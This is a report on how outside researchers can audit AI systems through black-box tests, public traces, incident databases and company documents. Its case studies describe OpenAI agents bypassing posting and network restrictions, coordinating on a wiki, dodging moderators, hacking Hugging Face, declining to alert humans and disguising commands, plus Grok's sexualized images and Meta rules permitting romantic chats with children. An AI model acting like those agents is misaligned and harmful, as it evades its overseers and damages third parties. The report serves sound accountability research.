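*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can properly audit a model from its replies alone. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers try the ones they think are relevant and miss failures they did not imagine. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor with the model's weights could calculate which prompts are most likely to make it fail, and could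 retrain it to expose hidden abilities.

Casper and colleagues accept that black-box tests can show that a failure exists, which is usually enough for an alert. Someone who raises an alert is asking an official to investigate and claims only that the model has at least one serious failure of a certain kind, whereas an auditor who approves the model claims that it has none. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box tests have the advantage of showing how the system behaves in practice.

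This reply is convincing when the failure is visible, as when an agent logs in to a forbidden account, but much less so when the alert concerns a hidden cause. The experts in Taylor and colleagues' experiment saw real oddities in the three normal models and wrongly concluded that the models were sandbagging. An outside researcher should therefore report what the model did and leave the explanation to someone with more access.

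Charnock and colleagues describe the kinds of access that would help. They suggest that the deepest access, including the model's internal values, may be best reserved for models whose abilities have risen sharply, because it carries the greatest risk of leaks. The table below draws mainly on their account.

| Source of error | Access that would reduce it |
|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | More time, retraining on the tester's own data, details of the developer's test methods |
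| Safeguards that mask a capability | A version without refusal training, filters the tester can switch off, raw reasoning |
| Deliberate underperformance | Retraining, raw reasoning, internal values |
| Evaluation awareness | Raw reasoning, internal values, full records of the developer's own tests |
| Models the public cannot test | Access before release and to versions from earlier in training |
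| Contrived scenarios | Recent private conversations to replay |
| Models that change without notice | Lasting access to one fixed version |

Outside researchers can correct many of the errors that exaggerate danger by adding a missing comparison group or having an expert check the answers. They can arrange both without the developer's help, and more access would not supply either. They have much less control over errors that hide danger.

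## Observing what models do in public

Models leave traces on websites, social networks and other companies' servers. Outside researchers can study these traces without prompting a model, and the traces sometimes come from models the public cannot test. The main difficulties are identifying whose model left a trace and estimating how often similar behavior leaves none.

Researchers used evidence of models' public behavior in two cases in 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on an almost forgotten German website. In the other, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted sexualized images so openly that researchers only needed to count them.

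### Messages on a German wiki

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had no tip-off and were not auditing OpenAI's systems.

The researchers looked for sites where an agent that was only supposed to read the web could also write on it. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which kinds of software had this weakness. Its list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They used a script to explore each category further, and one of Kimi's first suggestions was an old wiki program similar to the one behind the German site.

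In late August they found DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, appeared on September 4 and describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki. The agents used 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

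The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then about 43 minutes to prepare for the next, without knowing what it would be. OpenAI had let the agents read websites but tried to stop them from posting. The agents found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to share answers and methods of getting around their restrictions.

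An agent first tried to edit a public wiki on May 11, and the first successful post on DseWiki followed on May 24. A human moderator removed some of the posts on June 2, apparently taking them for spam. Activity jumped on June 16, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. On June 19, one of them noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name would come last. The next day, an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and another reported 14 minutes later that it had worked. The posts stopped abruptly on June 22 and resumed briefly on July 1 and 2.

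### Tracing the posts to OpenAI

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Such names are weak evidence, especially because the agents had also impersonated the wiki's moderators.

The site's public logs gave better evidence because they recorded IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reported that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But Azure has many other customers, and the agents also used other cloud services and Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

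The most persuasive evidence was the timing of human visits. IP addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in the logs on June 21. The agents, which had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped posting the next day. On June 26, the site received visits from 33 OpenAI-linked addresses. A hoaxer could have invented the names and rented space on Azure, but could hardly have arranged for visitors from OpenAI to arrive just before the posts stopped. Curiosity about another company's agents might explain the visits, but not why the agents stopped.

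The researchers were more confident about some steps than others, and their wording made this clear.

| Claim | Main evidence | The researchers' confidence | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents were OpenAI's | Names, cloud service, visits from OpenAI addresses | They "appear to be" OpenAI's | OpenAI confirmed it |
| OpenAI discovered the posts in June | First visits on June 21 | "We believe" so | OpenAI's statement gave no date |
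| OpenAI stopped the agents | Activity collapsed a day after the first visits | "Likely" | OpenAI's statement did not settle it |
| Other agents attacked Hugging Face | Comparison of the two incidents | "Probably" | OpenAI also called the incidents unrelated |

The researchers could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They also lacked the agents' chains of thought, which would have helped explain their strategy. Willison asked how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki, which the posts could not show. He suggested that training might have rewarded earlier agents for using it, so that later ones started out knowing where to look, but only OpenAI could check this.

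The case provides some evidence about agents that public testing could not reach, because they were running only inside OpenAI. But the posts do not identify the model, so they are poor evidence about whether any product on sale would behave the same way.

### How readers found more sites

Von Arx and colleagues released the posts as a download and in a searchable viewer. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, removed personal information, and left out ordinary visitors' contributions except for moderators' deletions. They also warned that visiting the original site would publicly record a reader's IP address. Some deleted pages are lost because DseWiki keeps only edits longer than 64 characters and another affected site keeps only those longer than 100.

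Willison turned the data into a public database on the day of publication. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases.

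Volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers soon listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Von Arx and colleagues added ten sites to their report. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more and said one user's access key had ended up in a public log. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, told Reuters in a story carried by Euronext that he had found messages on at least ten sites. These lists may overlap, so adding their counts could overstate the total.

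Most of the volunteers' finds were only a few posts each. Many had no independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not trace most of them to a company. Matching names and phrases is a good way to find candidates, but it becomes less reliable once the examples are public, because a prankster can copy them. A later find is much stronger evidence if the site's own records or an archived copy date the posts to before September 4.

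### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. It complained that Reuters, which broke the story, and the researchers had both refused its request for an advance copy. An advance copy would have let the company correct errors, but the central claim did not need correcting. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that on September 5 OpenAI said its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards and that such incidents called for more transparency.

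OpenAI did not say when it learned of the posts. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The visits recorded in the logs suggest that somebody at the company knew by June 21, but they don't show whether its executives did.

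OpenAI had disclosed very little about the wiki before the researchers published. Its August report on Hugging Face did not explicitly mention the site. In a letter to the company, Representative Greg Casar (2026) quoted a footnote from its August 31 reply to his questions about "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026". Casar wrote that OpenAI declined to describe or count these activities. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when.

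OpenAI argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. It regarded the posts as misalignment, meaning the agents had not followed human intentions, and said they resembled cases it had already disclosed. It also said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish a framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* found some merit in the argument. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people, property or the environment. A disused wiki full of messages does not clearly fit either category. Reports under the code also go to officials, so even a prompt report would not have informed the public.

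OpenAI also cited its own analysis to dispute a claim by Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, that the activity was a hacking attempt. Anyone can edit DseWiki, so an ordinary post did not require a break-in. However, the agents got around OpenAI's own controls to post there, and Von Arx and colleagues found that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki. "Hacking" fairly describes the attempts to exploit those flaws, but not all 18,000 posts. Outside researchers can avoid this kind of argument by describing each act separately.

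### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, investigated it using its own server records, which the public lacks, but did not know at first whose agents were responsible. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company reported in mid-July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. Over a weekend, the agents took tens of thousands of actions. They uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, gained wider access to the company's systems and stole internal credentials. Hugging Face had seen no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public.

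On July 21, OpenAI said two of its most capable models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Hugging Face had correctly described the attacker and its methods before anyone publicly named the developer. A victim's report can therefore help a regulator even when it names no company, because the regulator can ask each likely developer to check its logs.

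OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, to examine the case. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems. The first message was a request for help with an impossible hacking task. The investigators also had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and learned that one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI.

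The transcripts included reasoning the public could never have observed. One agent recognized that attacking outside systems was beyond its task but concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that only a handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI to what the others were doing, and none did. When one suggested contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering" (manipulating people to gain access). Agents also tried to hide how they got their answers, and eventually found a way to appear to run one command while running another.

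The researchers who found the wiki knew much less about the agents' motives, because they could read the agents' messages to one another but not their private reasoning. However, they chose where to look and which dates to cover. Casar wrote that OpenAI had restricted the on-site team to the period from June 26 to July 13. That was longer than the week mentioned in press reports, but it started too late to include the messages from May. METR listed as an open question whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and the wiki provided some evidence that it was.

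Wiedermann-Möller also reported signs that agents had been probing Hugging Face since May 13, about eight weeks before the main attack. If OpenAI's agents left these signs, their activity began well before the period the on-site team could study. Confirming the source would take records from OpenAI and Hugging Face, because internet probing is common and much of it has nothing to do with AI.

Public traces can also outlast attempts to remove them. After OpenAI and Hugging Face had taken down material from the attack, someone using an AI coding tool found a public copy of some of the attack code. A researcher who finds such code should tell the affected company before publishing it, in case the code or any exposed credentials still work.

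### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis or underwear. Because Grok's official account posted the results as public replies, researchers could easily attribute the images to Grok and concentrate on counting them.

The European nonprofit AI Forensics published the first large count in early January. It collected about 50,000 requests to Grok and 20,000 of the images Grok posted between December 25 and January 1. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not all of those images were sexualized.

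The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images that looked like photographs in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8, or 190 a minute, and about 23,000 sexualized images of children. CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from a list of about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in that period. An AI classifier judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualized images that looked like photographs. Reviewers checked the images that the classifier flagged as possibly showing children and counted 101 sexualized ones. CCDH then scaled both counts up to all 4.6 million images.

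The random sample is large, so sampling error is small. The 95% interval for the estimate of 3 million images is about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so its interval is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

The classifier could introduce a much larger error. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95%, which combines two measures: precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualized, and recall, the share of sexualized images that the classifier flags. If N is the number of flagged images, the true number is:

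N × precision / recall

An F1 score of 95% can mean 90.5% precision with perfect recall, or the reverse, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million. CCDH could have narrowed that range by reporting precision and recall separately.

The definition of "sexualized" matters even more. CCDH included pictures of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. It did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many images were made without the subject's consent, or how many originals already showed someone in a swimsuit. The New York Times counted only sexualized images of women, using an approach it described as conservative, and estimated 1.8 million out of 4.4 million images over nine days. The two estimates differ greatly, but both support the claim that Grok was producing such images on a very large scale.

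CCDH also had an obvious conflict of interest, because X was still suing it over its earlier research. This is less of a concern because the Times made a separate estimate and CCDH published its definition and sample size.

xAI answered some early press questions with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies". On January 9, X limited the use of Grok's account for making images to paying subscribers. On January 14, it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. This does not directly contradict CCDH's figure for children, since an image can be sexualized without nudity.

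On January 12, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act. The British data protection authority began an inquiry into X and xAI in early February. The European Commission ordered X on January 8 to keep its records about Grok and opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on January 26.

CCDH published its estimate on January 22, after X had changed the service and Ofcom had acted. The visible images and victims' complaints had been enough to get officials' attention. The estimate was still useful for judging scale, which affects how serious a breach is. It would have been harder to make if the researchers had waited, because X was already removing posts, although 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on January 15.

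The scandal also contributed to a change in the law. Members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI "nudification" apps in January, while the Grok images were in the news, and the EU later added one to the AI Act. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had taken effect. These events link the ban to the scandal, but not to either nonprofit's figures.

### Incident databases

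Several organizations collect reports of harm caused by AI, which researchers can use to check whether an apparent failure has happened before. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors review them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarize them.

The wiki case shows why researchers should read the original sources before counting entries. The OECD monitor had at least three entries for it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dated the events to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) put their start in May 2023. Both dates are years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, although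 the researchers thought that different agents were involved. Anyone who counted these entries would record three incidents instead of one.

Databases also contain only what somebody noticed and reported, a problem known as selection bias. Suppose people notice 10% of failures and report half of those, and journalists cover a fifth of the reports. A database built from news stories would then contain 1% of all failures. If journalists became more interested and covered two-fifths of the reports, entries would double even though the models had not changed.

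A developer's openness can have the same effect. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. METR included only incidents with enough detail to assess, and Anthropic may have published more detail, so the counts do not show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. If regulators treated the counts as a ranking, they would penalize the company that disclosed more. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

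Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate unless we also knew how many times the model could have failed. Suppose a database lists 30 incidents for a chatbot with 300 million users and ten for a chatbot with 20 million. The second has five times as many incidents per user. CCDH could report a percentage because it knew roughly how many images Grok had posted. Only OpenAI has the equivalent number for the wiki.

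*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, including logs of the agent's activity and reasoning, documents about the system, and details of the tools it used. In the paper's example, an agent with access to a user's computer changed the settings until the machine became unusable. An outside observer would see only a broken computer, but the records could show whether the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning or a faulty tool was to blame.

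### Shared and donated conversations

Most conversations with chatbots are private, but some users publish theirs or give them to researchers. WildChat, the collection that OpenAI's researchers used to estimate failure rates, contains conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. Many services let users download their chat histories, and other researchers ask volunteers to share theirs.

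Donated chat histories can show how a problem develops over weeks, which a short test cannot. Jared Moore and colleagues, for example, studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use such a collection to learn what harmful conversations have in common, but not to estimate how often chatbots harm people, because the study included only people who had already reported harm. Comparing their histories with those of similar users who reported no harm would help identify which features of the conversations are unusual.

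Conversations that people post online are even less typical, since users tend to share replies that are funny, impressive or alarming. One search of more than 183,000 transcripts shared on X found 698 incidents in which a model appeared to scheme, that is, to covertly pursue aims its user had not given it. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. More people were also using AI agents during that time, and interest in the subject may have made users more likely to post examples. Together, these could explain the increase even if models had become no more likely to scheme.

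Shared conversations can also mislead about a single case. A screenshot is easy to fake. A link to a conversation on the developer's own site is better evidence that the model wrote the words, but it may omit standing instructions the user gave beforehand. A researcher can ask the user for the full exported history and try the same messages on the same version of the model. If the behavior recurs, the researcher can report how often it occurred for that prompt over a known number of attempts.

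## Reading published and leaked company documents

AI developers publish long documents about their models' risks, and an outside researcher can compare the promises in them with what the company did. This takes no special access and often no testing. Leaked documents are rarer and harder to trust, but unlike a model's replies, they can show what a company knew and approved.

### Comparing promises with conduct

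The researcher starts by listing what the company promises in its safety framework for each level of risk. The system card should then show which level the new model reached and which safeguards the company had in place at release. If the company promised a safeguard for that level but the card does not describe it, the researcher has reason to ask about the omission.

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may have more than one framework, so anyone alleging a breach has to establish which document the law covers. OpenAI has long used its Preparedness Framework to classify models, but in May 2026 it also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. Anthropic also has two. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an objection by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode,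 that the company's "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its main safety policy and put no binding limits on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

Companies also revise their frameworks, so the researcher needs the version in force when the model was released and should save a dated copy. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological or chemical weapons. If a model falls below a threshold that an earlier model crossed, the company may have moved the threshold.

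Comparing successive reports can reveal changes that a single report does not. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for known chemical and biological weapons. Someone who relied on the previous report would have overestimated those safeguards.

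### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

The complaint relied on a passage in the Preparedness Framework about models whose cybersecurity risk is "High". Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had promised special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

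Few people disputed the model's level. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch the company was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. A company could argue that a merely precautionary rating triggers no duties, but the card's statement about activating safeguards would make that argument difficult for OpenAI.

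The Midas Project then looked for the promised safeguards. At release, OpenAI listed safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement supported by threat intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). These measures could help stop criminals from misusing the model, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have added the specific safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* described the case as "evading the rules".

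OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card, but Calvin, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

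This reply narrowed the dispute, because OpenAI was arguing that it did not need the safeguards, not that it had them. What the framework meant remained in question. OpenAI's position is weaker because it published its clarification alongside the model that the clarification exempted. SB 53 lets companies change their frameworks, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release.

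The other question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, and admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But a model can outperform its rivals and still fall short of whatever standard OpenAI had in mind. The complaint justified asking OpenAI for its test results and experts' reasoning, but it did not prove a breach.

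The California Attorney General's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have published any finding about GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Missing risk assessments

The Midas Project made a simpler complaint in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said it would assess every new model and place it in one of three tiers for each of four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. The card for the preview version of GPT-5.6 didn't contain them either.

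OpenAI had published all three cards, so the complaint was about missing assessments. The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework its foundation for managing serious risks and said the newer document explained how its practices met regulators' requirements.

OpenAI had partly addressed this by rating Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, where it received the highest cybersecurity level, "Critical". But the Midas Project noted that this framework does not assess loss of control, so the rating could not replace the missing tier. The omission was conspicuous because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face.

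Anyone can check whether a card contains a tier, so this complaint is easier to verify than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but according to the Midas Project, the company had also committed to publishing its assessments. Before making such an accusation, a researcher should check appendices, change logs and other pages on the company's site, then ask the company where the assessment is. A saved copy of the card matters here too, since the company can add the missing section later.

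### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Critics also compared the Preparedness Framework with the Hugging Face attack. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the internal model involved appeared to meet the framework's Critical standard for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards before development continues. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, agreed. Both critics had only public accounts of the model's behavior, so Calvin sensibly asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating and what safeguards it planned.

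In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but it failed to follow its own internal policies. Like the Midas Project, the state's lawyers compared OpenAI's promises with its conduct, but they could also subpoena records.

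California brought the suit under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it does not decide the Midas Project's complaints. Pho (2026) had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, which may explain why the state used older laws.

California's complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure nobody could have found in system cards. The state accuses the company of otherwise answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but they suggest that even an official with legal powers may struggle to get the records behind a published assurance.

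### Authenticating a leaked document

A leaked document needs more checking than a published one because someone may have forged it, altered it, or left out pages that change its meaning. Length and a convincing corporate style are poor evidence of authenticity, since a language model can easily produce both. Researchers can check a leaked document in four ways.

| Check | What to look for | How it can mislead |
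|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who had the document, how they got it, and whether the researcher has the original file or a copy | A source may be honest but have received a fake |
| Metadata | Authors, dates and editing history stored in the file | Anyone can alter it, and copying a file may erase it |
| Company confirmation | A direct answer about the document and specific passages | A refusal to comment is neither a confirmation nor a denial |
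| Agreement with known facts | Names, dates, product details and observed behavior | A forger can copy facts that are already public |

Accurate details in a leaked document are much stronger evidence that it is genuine if they were not public when the researcher received it. Metadata can identify the source, so the researcher should remove it from any copy they share and keep the original somewhere secure. Trade-secret law may restrict publication even if the document is genuine.

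Reuters' 2025 report on Meta's chatbot rules shows how useful company confirmation can be. Reuters had obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Global News carried the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which said the rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example permitted a chatbot to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

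Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. This is stronger than a simple confirmation because it means those passages had been in the document. The document also fitted earlier reporting by The Wall Street Journal that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but that would have been weak evidence alone, since a forger could have read the same articles.

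Asking the company about a document gives the company time to change it, so a researcher should first save copies and record any related chatbot behavior.

### Drafts and policies

A genuine document may still be only a draft, or may contain an idea that one employee suggested and everyone else rejected. To count as policy, it should show some sign that the company adopted it, such as a record of approval, an effective date, or evidence that employees used it.

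The Meta document had some of these signs. According to its text, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta may well have had another policy that prohibited such conversations, but the passages were in approved guidance for the people building the chatbots, so it would be misleading to treat them as a discarded draft.

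Meta's document described which replies its chatbots were permitted to give, not how they usually behaved. It stated that the permitted replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Stone also acknowledged that Meta had inconsistently enforced its rules against sexualized conversations with minors. A researcher would still have had to test the chatbots to find out how often they flirted with children.

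Mowshowitz described Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill as stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and objected to how much state law it would override. Calvin criticized Anthropic for sharing the draft with Congress. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

Anthropic sent its draft to Congress, so the document is fair evidence of what the company was asking lawmakers to consider in 2026. A draft that stays on an employee's computer may not be evidence of the company's position at all. Anthropic might later have changed the text, so the draft is not evidence of its final position, and it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's models are safe.

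### Evidence of knowledge and intent

If a chatbot flirts with a researcher who is using an account registered to a 13-year-old, the company can say that a filter failed or that the model misinterpreted the request. That explanation is much less plausible if a written company rule permits the conversation, because someone at the company had considered the case and decided to allow it.

Willison (2025) called documents like Meta's some of the best available descriptions of what behavior to expect from chatbots. Such documents also show who may have known about a problem and when, which the road tests in the Volkswagen case could not do.

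A leaked document rarely proves everything about intent. The approvals recorded in Meta's document do not show that every approver read the passage about the eight-year-old, or that senior executives knew of it. A reader also cannot infer the motive. An employee may have written the rule to make the chatbots more engaging, or may have tried to set a limit for difficult cases and set it badly. Emails, earlier drafts and comments on them could help distinguish these explanations.

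Senator Josh Hawley asked Meta for such records on August 15, 2025. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he announced that the Senate subcommittee he chaired would investigate whether Meta's products enabled crimes against children and whether the company had misled the public or regulators.

The leak let Hawley name the document he wanted. He demanded every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, including regional variants, along with a list of the products they governed. He also asked for safety reviews, incident logs, and records showing who had decided to change the rules, when and why. Meta had until September 19 to respond and had to preserve relevant messages immediately, including those on personal devices used for work.

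These requests cover information missing from the leaked document. The drafts could show how the passages got into the rules, and the incident logs could show whether children had encountered such conversations. Hawley also asked for drafts of Meta's public statements about child safety. Comparing those with the internal rules could show whether the company had told people something it knew was untrue.

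Senator Markey also cited the rules in a letter to Meta, but used them to support his earlier demand that the company keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He noted that Meta supposedly barred children from its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly included examples involving them.

### Evidence missing from public reports

Even a careful reader of published documents can be too reassured, because the company chooses which evidence to publish. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes read the internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

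The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

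The public report has a detailed appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, with test results and a section on important limitations. But some of the most useful examples were missing, so a reader could have studied the whole appendix and still rated the monitoring too highly.

METR's review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues used no other internal evidence. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but only asked for minor changes, and METR kept its conclusions. Even without redactions, the review may not have shown the public everything METR had read.

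Small differences in wording can also matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added privately that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

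A poorly supported conclusion can still be correct. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence for the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. An outside researcher who finds similar faults should therefore report that the company has not supported its claim, without concluding that the claim is false.

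Evaluators with privileged access can help the public judge what is missing from published documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the redactions planned for the public version of the report, which Anthropic gave METR in full. METR's October assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it had removed information that might help other developers progress faster. Outside researchers cannot check that explanation, but they can give the table to an official with the power to demand the missing evidence.

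## Deciding whether the evidence justifies an alarm

An outside researcher with worrying evidence can err by raising an alarm about a safe model or by staying silent about a dangerous one. Waiting for more evidence makes a false alarm less likely, but it gives a real danger more time to cause harm. How much evidence the researcher needs therefore depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

### The threshold rule

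Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of a missed danger. An alarm is a mistake only if the danger is not real, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Silence is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × L. Raising the alarm is better when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

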